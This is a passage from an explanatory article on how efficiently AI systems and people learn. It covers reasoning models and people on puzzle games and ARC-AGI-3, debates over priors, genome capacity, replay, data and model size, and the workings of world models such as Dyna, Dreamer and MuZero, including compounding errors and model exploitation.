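The other six reasoning models were between V4-Pro and EMPA. A distance doesn't show which learner was faster. V4-Pro took a median of 65 steps, averaged over the games, slightly fewer than the 73 for people.

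The ratios hide large differences between games. DDQN's median was 261 steps in Helper, where people's was 71, but 23,940 in Zelda, where people's was 62. EfficientZero's distance from people includes its practice on three easier levels that the researchers designed for each game. Its medians in the paper's appendix are much closer to people's, probably because they exclude this practice.

Careless training probably doesn't explain DDQN's poor result. Botos and colleagues fixed seven errors in an earlier version of the program, including one that limited its random exploration to two of the six actions. They also tried 256 combinations of settings for each game.

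The distance is calculated only from levels the learner won, so a weak learner can look human-like if it wins a few easy levels quickly. The smallest reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12 of 108 levels, yet its distance was smaller than EMPA's. The share of levels won is therefore just as important, but the paper gives two different sets of figures for it.

| Learner | Levels won, main text | Levels won, appendix |
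|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 87% |
| EMPA | 64% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 59% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 80% |
| DDQN | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 50% |

For the reasoning models, the likely explanation is that the appendix leaves out levels they never reached. A model had to win a level twice in a row to move on, so one hard level could end its run. Qwen3.5-9B played 12 runs and won 12 levels. If each run ended on a level it couldn't win, it reached 24 levels and won half of them, which matches the appendix. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3.2 gives 70 wins out of 82 levels, or 85%, close to the appendix's 87%. The appendix averages the win rates of the separate games, which could explain the remaining difference.

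This doesn't explain every difference between the text and the appendix. EMPA's figure is lower in the appendix, and the figure for people on Plaque Attack is 49% in the text but 86% in the appendix.

Neither set of results allows an exact comparison with people. People moved on after 60 seconds even if they hadn't won, so they could try every level, while a model that got stuck never reached the later ones. The results in the main text therefore make the models look weaker relative to people. Those in the appendix make the models look stronger because they leave out later levels, which are often harder.

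A fairer comparison applies the rule of two wins in a row to every player and counts the levels each one reaches. On this measure, the better reasoning models progressed at about the same rate as people and reached an average of four to six levels within 1,600 steps. DDQN and EfficientZero rarely got past the first two or three levels. Reasoning models still did much worse than people in some games, such as Lemmings and Avoid George.

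People also improved more after their first win. Their later wins on the same level took a median of 32 steps, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one appeared in their written reasoning. This was most common in the smaller Qwen models.

DeepSeek V3.2 won 65% of levels with written reasoning, but only 18% when the researchers turned it off. Reasoning uses computation but no environment steps, so the models were partly replacing experience with computation.

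Botos and colleagues also used each learner's internal activity to predict activity in people's brains. The reasoning models' predictions were about ten times as accurate as those of the other learners. This suggests that the reasoning models and people represent the games in somewhat similar ways, but not necessarily that they learn in similar ways, because the models were only processing recorded positions.

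The researchers can't tell how much the reasoning models had already learned about games like these from their training data. People also had experience with other games, while DDQN and EfficientZero started with none.

### Action efficiency on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported that frontier models scored under 1%.

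The foundation also tested about 500 members of the public. The released dataset covers 458 people, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Participants came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and had one attempt at each game. They received a fixed payment plus $5 for each game they completed.

ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two people completed each one. But in the 25 public games, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, compared with two of the 14 who tried the hardest.

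The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score for the level is

(median person's actions / model's actions)²

If the median person needs 10 actions, a model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The maximum for a level is 115%, so a lucky shortcut can't make up for many poor levels. Later levels count for more, and a model that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 66.7% for the game. The final score is the average over all games.

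Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can write pages of reasoning or use other software between two moves without lowering its score. The benchmark therefore measures how much interaction a model needs, but not how much computation.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two set-ups. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The adapted set-up uses a company's own tools for long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, these tools preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress the earlier conversation.

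GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one.

In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is a strong result because the median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could complete the games.

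GPT-6 Astra's scores depended more on whether it kept its earlier reasoning than on how much it reasoned before each move. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted set-up at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up. ARC Prize also found that the adapted runs used 49% less text on games that the model completed in both set-ups.

Even so, achieving the low number of actions was expensive. The run behind the 96% figure cost $17,332. It used games from outside the public set, of which there are at most 110, so it cost at least about $158 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses.

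A model can also try out moves without using any actions. In a separate test with a code interpreter, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that modelled a game's rules and searched for a solution. In one maze game, it wrote different programs to find a path, fight guards and predict patrols. The people in the study had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its software together.

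In games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the best pretrained models need about as few actions as people. These games are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so ARC Prize doesn't present a near-perfect score as evidence that a model can learn any task as efficiently as a person. The action counts exclude the models' pretraining and everything people had learned before they arrived at the test centre.

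## What explains the difference between animals and reinforcement learning?

People need less experience to learn a new task than an agent that starts from scratch, partly because they already know a great deal, but researchers disagree about how much of the difference this explains. The other possible explanations are planning, the replay of memories, the brain's size, what evolution builds into the brain, and innate rewards such as curiosity.

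Three writers took up the question in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people learn from up to a million times less data than the best AI models and that none of the usual explanations accounts for this. Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons, models that are small next to a brain, and training that makes too little use of learned world models. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, agrees that many of the comparisons are unequal but thinks the brain can do things that no known learning algorithm can.

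### Hiding what people know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. Players knew the controls but not the goal. The researchers then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, without changing the layout or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version for up to 30 minutes.

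| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects drawn as something misleading, such as spikes as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
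| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Objects, meanings, surfaces and similarities all hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Knowing what a key is for helps people play the game. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 people did when both were plain blocks. Knowing that distinct objects are worth visiting helps even more, since adding decoys raised players' times from 4.3 minutes to 7.7.

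Dubey and colleagues trained an agent on a smaller game with similar changes to check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see. Hiding objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces made no significant difference, but the agent needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same detectors across the whole screen.

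These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference between people and the agent comes from visual cues. In a simple game of this kind, people needed about 3,000 key inputs and the agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the cues in the larger game made people 11 times slower. If the two games are comparable, the cues account for a factor of 11, which leaves a factor of about 120 to explain.

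Some of that 120 may come from knowledge the experiment left intact. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning the original game on its side, or reversing its arrow keys, raised players' time to about three minutes. The researchers also built a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the controls. They found it extremely hard even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times, but they report no times for it.

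The factor of 11 is also probably too low. Many people gave up on the hardest version, even after the researchers raised the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25, and the 30-minute limit cut off the slowest players.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people moved a robot straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

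The results from the puzzle games described earlier also suggest that prior knowledge helps explain the difference. EMPA, which started with a list of possible kinds of rule, needed a number of steps much closer to the human number than DDQN did, which started with no prior knowledge.

### What the genome can hold

Many animals can do difficult things with little or no practice. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species build the kind of burrow their biological parents build.

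Innate abilities also make learning easier. Rats have place cells, brain cells that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and these form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The ability to make such maps is innate, though the animal has to learn the contents of each one. This may be one reason mice learned the labyrinth so quickly.

According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), newborn chicks raised with a single object learn to recognise it from new angles, while machine learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images. But a single object provides many samples. At ten views a second, a chick that watched its object for ten hours would see 360,000 images of it.

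One response to the million-fold gap is that evolution pretrained the brain over billions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can carry two bits, for a total of 0.75 gigabytes. Patel uses 3 gigabytes, but even that is much smaller than the largest AI models, which take up terabytes. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a list of the connections in the human cortex would need 100,000 to a million times as much information as the genome can hold.

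The genome can still hold rules for wiring a brain. To test how much such rules can achieve, Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network as an artificial genome. The small network receives labels for two neurons in a large network and calculates how strongly to connect them. The researchers trained the large network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

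For recognising handwritten digits, the small network had about 322 times fewer parameters than the large network it built. The large network was 94% accurate before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. When the small network had 1,038 times fewer parameters, the accuracy was 79%. For classifying colour photographs into ten categories, a small network with 92 times fewer parameters built a large one that was 76% accurate before training, compared with 89% after full training.

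These networks started out more accurate, but in the photograph task they then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had already reached the same accuracy. The network built for digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. Transfer worked better from photographs to house numbers, where rebuilding only the first two layers from the artificial genome helped more than copying the trained layers directly.

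Patel's argument therefore rules out a genome that lists every connection in a trained brain, but it is compatible with a good deal of innate skill. The experiment doesn't show how much, because compressing a small image classifier by a factor of a few hundred is far from compressing a cortex by a factor of 100,000.

Patel thinks evolution mainly found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define what the brain tries to improve. A possible analogy is meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks until it can learn a new one quickly. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes the resulting networks as sample-efficient but limited to one domain, while ordinary learning algorithms are general but inefficient. Mice seem to have a similar limitation, since they learned the labyrinth far faster than the steering-wheel task.

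### Curiosity and other innate rewards

Animals get reward signals from pain, social approval and novelty, so they don't have to wait for food to learn whether they're doing well. Designers can imitate the novelty signal by giving an agent a bonus for reaching states it can't yet predict.

A curiosity bonus can determine whether an agent succeeds at all. In Dubey and colleagues' smaller game, which gave a reward only at the end, an agent with such a bonus finished after about 4 million steps. The standard algorithm A3C was still far from finishing after 10 million steps, and so was a systematic search.

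But that was still 1,300 times as many as people needed. Agent57, a later program with several kinds of novelty reward, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge, but needed tens of billions of frames of play. Curiosity solves much of the problem of finding a reward, but other parts of learning remain slow.

Children can also choose what to look at and ask about what they don't understand. Choosing the most informative examples could in theory account for the whole gap, according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, but the things children choose don't look especially informative.

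### Planning and the replay of memories

People can imagine the results of an action before they take it. Knoche considers this the main algorithmic difference between the brain and current language models, whose reinforcement learning uses the results of real attempts rather than a learned model of the environment.

Planning with a learned model wasn't enough by itself to match people in the puzzle games. EfficientZero V2 has such a model, but it differed from people about as much as the model-free DDQN did when its practice on easier levels was counted. EfficientZero V2 still had to learn from scratch how objects behave, so its model was of little use at first.

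The brain may also learn from the same experience more than once. When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in the order of the places it passes. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. Later recordings showed the cells repeating whole routes in order within a fraction of a second. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that rats resting after a run also replay it backwards.

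Replaying events backwards is an efficient way to learn from a reward. In the tic-tac-toe example at the start, the first win raised the value of the last position to 0.1, but the position before it stayed at 0 because it had been updated before the win. Replaying that game backwards would raise the last position to 0.19 and then the earlier one to 0.019, without a second game.

Anoopum Gupta and colleagues reported in 2010 that rats' place cells sometimes fired in sequences matching shortcuts the rats had never taken. This kind of replay resembles an imagined rollout, while replay of real routes is closer to experience replay. Replay seems to matter for learning. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats in a maze and, as the rats rested afterwards, used stimulation to interrupt the bursts of brain activity in which replay occurs. Those rats learned the maze less well than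 rats that received the same stimulation at slightly different moments.

These recordings don't show whether the brain uses replay to update estimates of future reward, as an algorithm would, or how much replay reduces the experience an animal needs. Replay in the hippocampus can't be essential to all fast learning, because the mutant mice with no hippocampus or neocortex also learned a complex route, though they took longer. Byrnes adds that an animal takes in little new information while absorbed in its memories, so replay partly replaces new experience.

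### How much data is a childhood?

Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The largest AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or pieces of words. The ratio of a model's training tokens to a person's words is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that this raises their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but even 100 billion is only a thousandth of 100 trillion. Knoche counts bits instead of tokens and gets the opposite result. One eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and the second eye adds perhaps 20%. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens receives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child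 receives 15 times as much.

Both counts have weaknesses. Nobody has a natural way to divide visual input into tokens, and most of the bits from the eye repeat those from a moment before.

Patel and Byrnes both argue that sensory data can't be what makes human learning efficient, because blind and deafblind people get much less of it and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal.

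The strength of this argument depends on how much information is missing. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, so a child blind from birth would receive less than 1% of the usual amount. Knoche estimates that the other senses together may carry as much as vision, so the child would still receive half. Patel also claims that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words, but gives no measurements. A deaf child whose parents sign may receive as much language as a hearing child. Deafblind people are the hardest case to judge, because few have been deafblind from birth. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

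Patel also objects that pretrained models still need a great deal of data for each new skill. An educated person can learn another programming language without being taught by a hundred professors, while AI companies pay many experts to produce examples of a single kind of task. Knoche points out that a pretrained model can often use unfamiliar software after reading the instructions once. This example concerns the information a model needs in its input, whereas Patel is counting the data needed to change its weights.

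*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some evidence that learning algorithms have improved more slowly than the data. Patel and Han trained small language models with methods and datasets published between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. But these factors measure compute efficiency, so they don't show how much less data the newer models need.

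### Would a bigger network need less data?

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Patel puts the largest AI models at about 5 trillion parameters, and Knoche uses an estimate of 10 trillion. Larger networks learn more from the same data, so size could explain part of the gap.

Patel's reply relies on a formula for the loss of a language model, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

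L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the two fractions satisfy

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gives α as 0.34 and β as 0.28, which makes the parameter term 0.82 times the data term. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its original size without raising the loss. The amount of data can therefore fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is close to the tenfold limit Patel gives. Increasing the number of parameters 15-fold, from 10 trillion to 150 trillion, would cut the data needed only about fourfold.

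If the formula applies to brains, this is a strong argument against size as an explanation for a million-fold gap. But the formula describes networks trained from scratch to predict text. It doesn't predict how many examples a larger pretrained network needs to learn its next skill, and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to.

The limit also applies only to networks whose size suits their data. If a network is too small, the parameter term alone can keep the loss above the target, however much data it gets. Knoche thinks the networks in self-driving cars are too small in this way. The computer in current Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters of four bits each. The brain has about 4,700 times as many synapses.

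### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager learns to drive with 20 hours of practice. The table compares this with the distances Knoche reports for two companies, and with Gigaflow, which learned by self-play in a simulator. The figures are based on an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour for the companies' cars and 16 waking hours a day for the teenager.

| Driver | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
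|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars, 200 million miles | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Gigaflow, 9,500 simulated years | 83 million | 4.2 million times | 900 times |
| Tesla cars under driver supervision, 10 billion miles | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

The ratio changes by a factor of almost 5,000 depending on what is counted. Patel accepts that childhood may count and still finds a 1,000- to 10,000-fold gap. Knoche treats childhood as pretraining and the driving lessons as a small amount of further training.

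The figures for the two companies are only a rough guide to how much driving experience their systems needed. They show how far the cars have driven, and the companies may have trained on only a small part of those recordings. The table also leaves out the learned simulations in which both companies train their systems. Before a company can release its cars, they also have to drive better than a newly licensed teenager, who crashes far more often than an experienced driver.

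Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on any of these ratios. He grants that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a company's entire dataset is unfair, and proposes an equal comparison. Any general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in real cars with little instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm could then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

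Knoche agrees that the right algorithm doesn't exist yet, but expects it to be similar to current ones. Knoche also thinks the finished system might be too large for a car's computer, which would explain why no company has built it. Byrnes rejects that explanation. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's challenge, so Knoche could be right even if Byrnes is right about the 30 hours.

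### Which claims an experiment could settle

Researchers could run Byrnes's test in a realistic driving simulator, where the size of a car's computer wouldn't matter. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours of experience. A system that learned to drive after that much experience and 30 hours of practice would refute his claim, but a failure would be evidence only against the algorithm tested.

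Knoche's claim about size is easier to test. A company could train networks of very different sizes on the same driving recordings and measure how much data each needs to reach the same crash rate. If the larger networks needed only slightly less data, small onboard computers would be a poor explanation for why self-driving cars need billions of miles of driving.

Testing a pretrained model on Dubey and colleagues' redrawn games would help show what its learning speed depends on. If hiding the visual cues slowed the model as much as it slowed people, both would probably be relying on similar knowledge. A similar experiment could test the role of replay by interrupting it in mice exploring the labyrinth and counting how many more rewards they needed to learn.

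In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) names a test that researchers can already run, which measures how fast a learner masters a video game it has never seen. Patel calls this one of the key ways people still differ from AI. But two months before Patel wrote this, GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median person on the small turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3. Patel's claim would have to be about longer or faster games, which researchers could test the same way.

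Whether childhood and evolution count as training data depends on the purpose of the comparison, so no experiment can settle it. A company deciding how many test cars to buy needs to know how much driving its system will need in total, while a researcher comparing learning algorithms has to give both learners the same background first.

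## How does a learned world model stand in for a simulator?

A world model predicts what would follow from an action, so an agent can practise on predicted steps instead of real ones. The agent still needs some real steps to train the model. Around 1990, Richard Sutton described an algorithm called Dyna that works this way, and later methods have kept its basic plan.

### Dyna on a small grid

Dyna's agent takes a real step, updates its values from the result, and adds the result to its model. It then makes several imagined updates. For each one, it picks a state and an action it has tried before, looks up the model's prediction, and applies the same learning rule it uses for real steps.

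Suppose a robot on a 4-by-4 grid starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, six moves away. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, which is safe because nothing in the grid is random. The robot happens to take a direct route on its first trip. The sixth move gets a value of 1, and the first five stay at 0 because the squares they led to had no value yet.

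Without a model, the value spreads back one move per trip. Even if the robot took the same route every time, it would need six trips before the first move had a value (0.59). With Dyna, the model contains all six moves after one trip. To spread the value back, the robot then has to replay the fifth move from the model, then the fourth, and so on to the first. If it picks moves at random, each of these five takes six tries on average.

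| Method | Real steps | Imagined updates | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Dyna, picking moves at random | 6 | 30 on average | 36 on average |
| Dyna, working backwards from the reward | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Random picking takes as many updates as having no model, but only six of them need a real step.

The model here is a table of remembered moves, so it can't predict the result of a move the robot hasn't tried. Later methods use neural networks, which can make predictions about new situations, but those predictions can be wrong.

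### Dreamer: predicting the whole picture

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which learns a policy almost entirely from imagined rollouts. One of its tasks is the video game Minecraft, where each observation includes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers.

An encoder network compresses the observation into a short set of codes, z. Another network, the sequence model, updates a memory, h, using the previous memory, codes and action. Together, h and z form the latent state, a compact summary of the situation. From the latent state, a decoder network reconstructs the observed image, and other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

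To run without the game, the model also has to produce codes for images it never receives. A network called the dynamics predictor does this by guessing z from h alone. Training reduces the loss

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The first term of the training loss measures errors in the predicted image, reward and continuation. The second moves the dynamics predictor's prediction towards the encoder's codes, and the third moves the codes towards the prediction, which makes them easier to predict. The third term has a small weight because the encoder could otherwise make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. For the same reason, the second and third terms stop affecting training once they are low enough.

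An imagined rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded moment. The actor, which is Dreamer's policy network, chooses an action. The sequence model updates h, the dynamics predictor supplies the new z, and the reward predictor supplies the reward. This repeats for 16 steps. The rollout doesn't use the decoder, so the computer doesn't generate images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the previous version of Dreamer, reports that skipping this step made it possible to run 2,500 imagined rollouts in parallel on one GPU.

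Sixteen steps cover less than a second of Minecraft, so a critic, which is a value function for latent states, estimates the rewards that would come later. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, if every step earned the same reward, the first 16 steps would account for less than 5% of the total value, and the rest would come from the critic's estimate.

The critic learns from the imagined rewards and, with a lower weight, from recorded ones. The actor learns by policy gradient, so an action becomes more likely if the imagined return is higher than the critic predicted. A small bonus keeps the actor's choices varied. In the real game, the actor chooses each action without looking ahead.

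Dreamer's latent state has to contain enough information to redraw the whole image, including clouds and leaves that have no effect on the task. *MuDreamer* (2024) introduces a variant that doesn't reconstruct images. But reconstruction also helps, because every image provides something to learn from, while thousands of steps may pass without a reward. When Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the latent state, they found Dreamer depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values.

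### MuZero: predicting only what the search needs

MuZero doesn't predict images at all. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from AlphaZero by replacing the rules inside the search with a learned model. It has three parts:

- The representation network turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state.
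- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to update the board after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. In MuZero's search, the dynamics network updates the hidden state instead. MuZero excludes illegal moves only in the actual current position. The network has learned to keep predicting the same result if the search continues past the end of a game.

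In a 200-move game of Go, with 800 simulations a move, AlphaZero runs about 160,000 simulations that rely on the rules. MuZero needs the rules only for the 200 moves it plays, but its self-play games still take place in the real environment.

To train the model, the program takes a recorded position and the next five actions. It runs the dynamics network through those actions and adds up the errors at each stage:

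l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

The predicted reward should match the recorded one. In board games the predicted value should match the final result, and in Atari it should match the next ten recorded rewards plus a later value estimate. The predicted move probabilities should match each move's share of the search visits.

This loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. MuZero can use the same hidden state for two screens that differ only in the colour of the sky, but it needs different hidden states for two that differ only in the position of a ball a few pixels wide.

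In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's exact rules, even when the programs searched for ten seconds a move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no improvement. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the model may be the reason.

### Learning again from old games

A stored game contains the choices of an older, weaker network. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches the stored positions again with the latest network and uses the new results as targets in 80% of its policy updates. It draws an average of two training samples from each position, while the standard version draws one from every ten positions. Each new search takes more computation but requires no further play.

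Ye and colleagues developed EfficientZero by making three changes to MuZero for tasks with little data. EfficientZero trains the predicted next hidden state to match the one computed from the actual next screen, so the model learns even from steps without a reward. It predicts the total reward over several steps, because the exact moment of a reward is often hard to predict. It also uses fewer recorded rewards when the data are old, because the current policy may no longer choose the later actions in an old game.

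Matching the hidden states helped most. Without it, scores were much lower in every game tested. Removing the correction for old data made little difference in games that EfficientZero already played well, such as Pong. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a successor that handles old data by combining two kinds of value target and needs fewer simulations per search.

| | Dreamer | MuZero | EfficientZero |
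|---|---|---|---|
| Must predict | Image, reward, end of episode, next latent state | Reward, value, policy | The same as MuZero, plus the next hidden state |
| May ignore | Very little of what is visible | Anything that doesn't affect those three | Details that the hidden state leaves out |
| Uses the model | To train the actor and critic | To choose actions and create training targets | To choose actions and create training targets |

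### How errors grow over a rollout

In an imagined rollout, each prediction starts from the previous one, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. If a model has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, 85% of 16-step rollouts contain no such mistake, compared with 37% of 100-step rollouts. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists these compounding errors among the field's persistent problems.

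A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how much harm a learned model's errors can do. Let ε be the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next states, after any action. Suppose that each reward is between 0 and 1, and that the model correctly predicts the reward for each state and action.

After t steps, the model's probability for any set of states can be wrong by at most tε, because each step adds at most ε. The average reward at that point can therefore also be wrong by at most tε. Adding this up over a rollout of H steps, starting from t = 0, gives

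|V_model − V_real| ≤ ε × [0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)] = εH(H − 1)/2

The possible error in a policy's value therefore grows roughly with the square of the rollout's length. The table shows the limit on this error for ε = 0.01.

| Steps in the rollout | Highest possible total reward | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 |

At 200 steps the guarantee is almost useless, because the estimate could be wrong by nearly the whole range of possible rewards. The model would have to be about 41 times as accurate at each step to reduce the 100-step error to 1.2.

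The model may overestimate the return of the policy that looks best and underestimate the return of the policy that is actually best. These errors add up, so the chosen policy's return can fall short of the best policy's by up to εH(H − 1), twice the maximum error in estimating a single policy's return.

These are worst cases, in which every error does as much harm as possible and nothing corrects it. A walking robot may recover from a badly predicted step, but a wrong prediction that a door is unlocked can spoil the rest of the plan.

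Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested world models of Minecraft for errors by having people play inside them. The players attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in a game that existed only as the model's predictions. They completed five tasks in an earlier model called Oasis, where large structures appeared after a player had placed only a few blocks. They completed 14 in Dreamer 4, the researchers' own model. Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play to make its predictions, and objects in a player's inventory sometimes changed over time.

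Part of the improvement came from how the network makes its predictions. Dreamer 4 generates each frame by removing noise in a few stages, and it predicts the clean version directly. Many such models instead predict the direction from the noisy version to the clean one, but the researchers found that this left fine errors that could build up over a long video. They also add a little noise to the earlier frames when the model is running, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

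### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

A policy trained in a world model learns to maximize predicted reward. If the model overestimates the reward an action leads to, training makes the policy more likely to take that action. This is called model exploitation, and it makes the model's error on the actions the policy favors larger than its average error.

For example, suppose every plan has a true value of 0, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among 10 plans will average 1.5. Among 1,000 plans it will average 3.2, but every plan is still worth 0, so searching more plans only selects a larger error.

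The policy is also likely to find plans for which the model has little data. Recordings of careful drivers include few cars leaving the road at speed, so a driving model trained on them may predict that a car can keep going across a field. The model's average error on recorded driving could still be low, because the recordings include so few such cases.

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a real, recorded state. Under the bound above, a single 100-step rollout can be wrong by up to 49.5 points, while each of ten 10-step rollouts can be wrong by only 0.45. Dreamer, with its 16-step rollouts, and MBPO, a 2019 method, both take this approach. But the agent then depends on a critic to estimate the reward after each rollout ends, and the critic can be wrong too.

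Another remedy is to use an ensemble, which is a set of models trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations. Suppose four models predict rewards of 2, 2, 8 and 8 for one action, and all four predict 4 for another. The first action has the higher average, 5, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average leaves 2 for the first action and 4 for the second, so the policy chooses the second.

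MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from fixed recordings, subtracts a penalty for the model's uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL, from the same year, ends the imagined episode with a low reward when the models' predictions differ too much. Both methods can reject a good action only because the recordings contain few examples of it. They also miss mistakes that all the models share.

Dreamer 4 also learned from a fixed set of recordings, without playing Minecraft itself. Its training penalized actions that the recorded players would have been unlikely to take. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used recordings of successful attempts to teach the policy to imitate players, but they trained the model's predictions on an unselected sample. A model trained mostly on successes might predict that every attempt succeeds.

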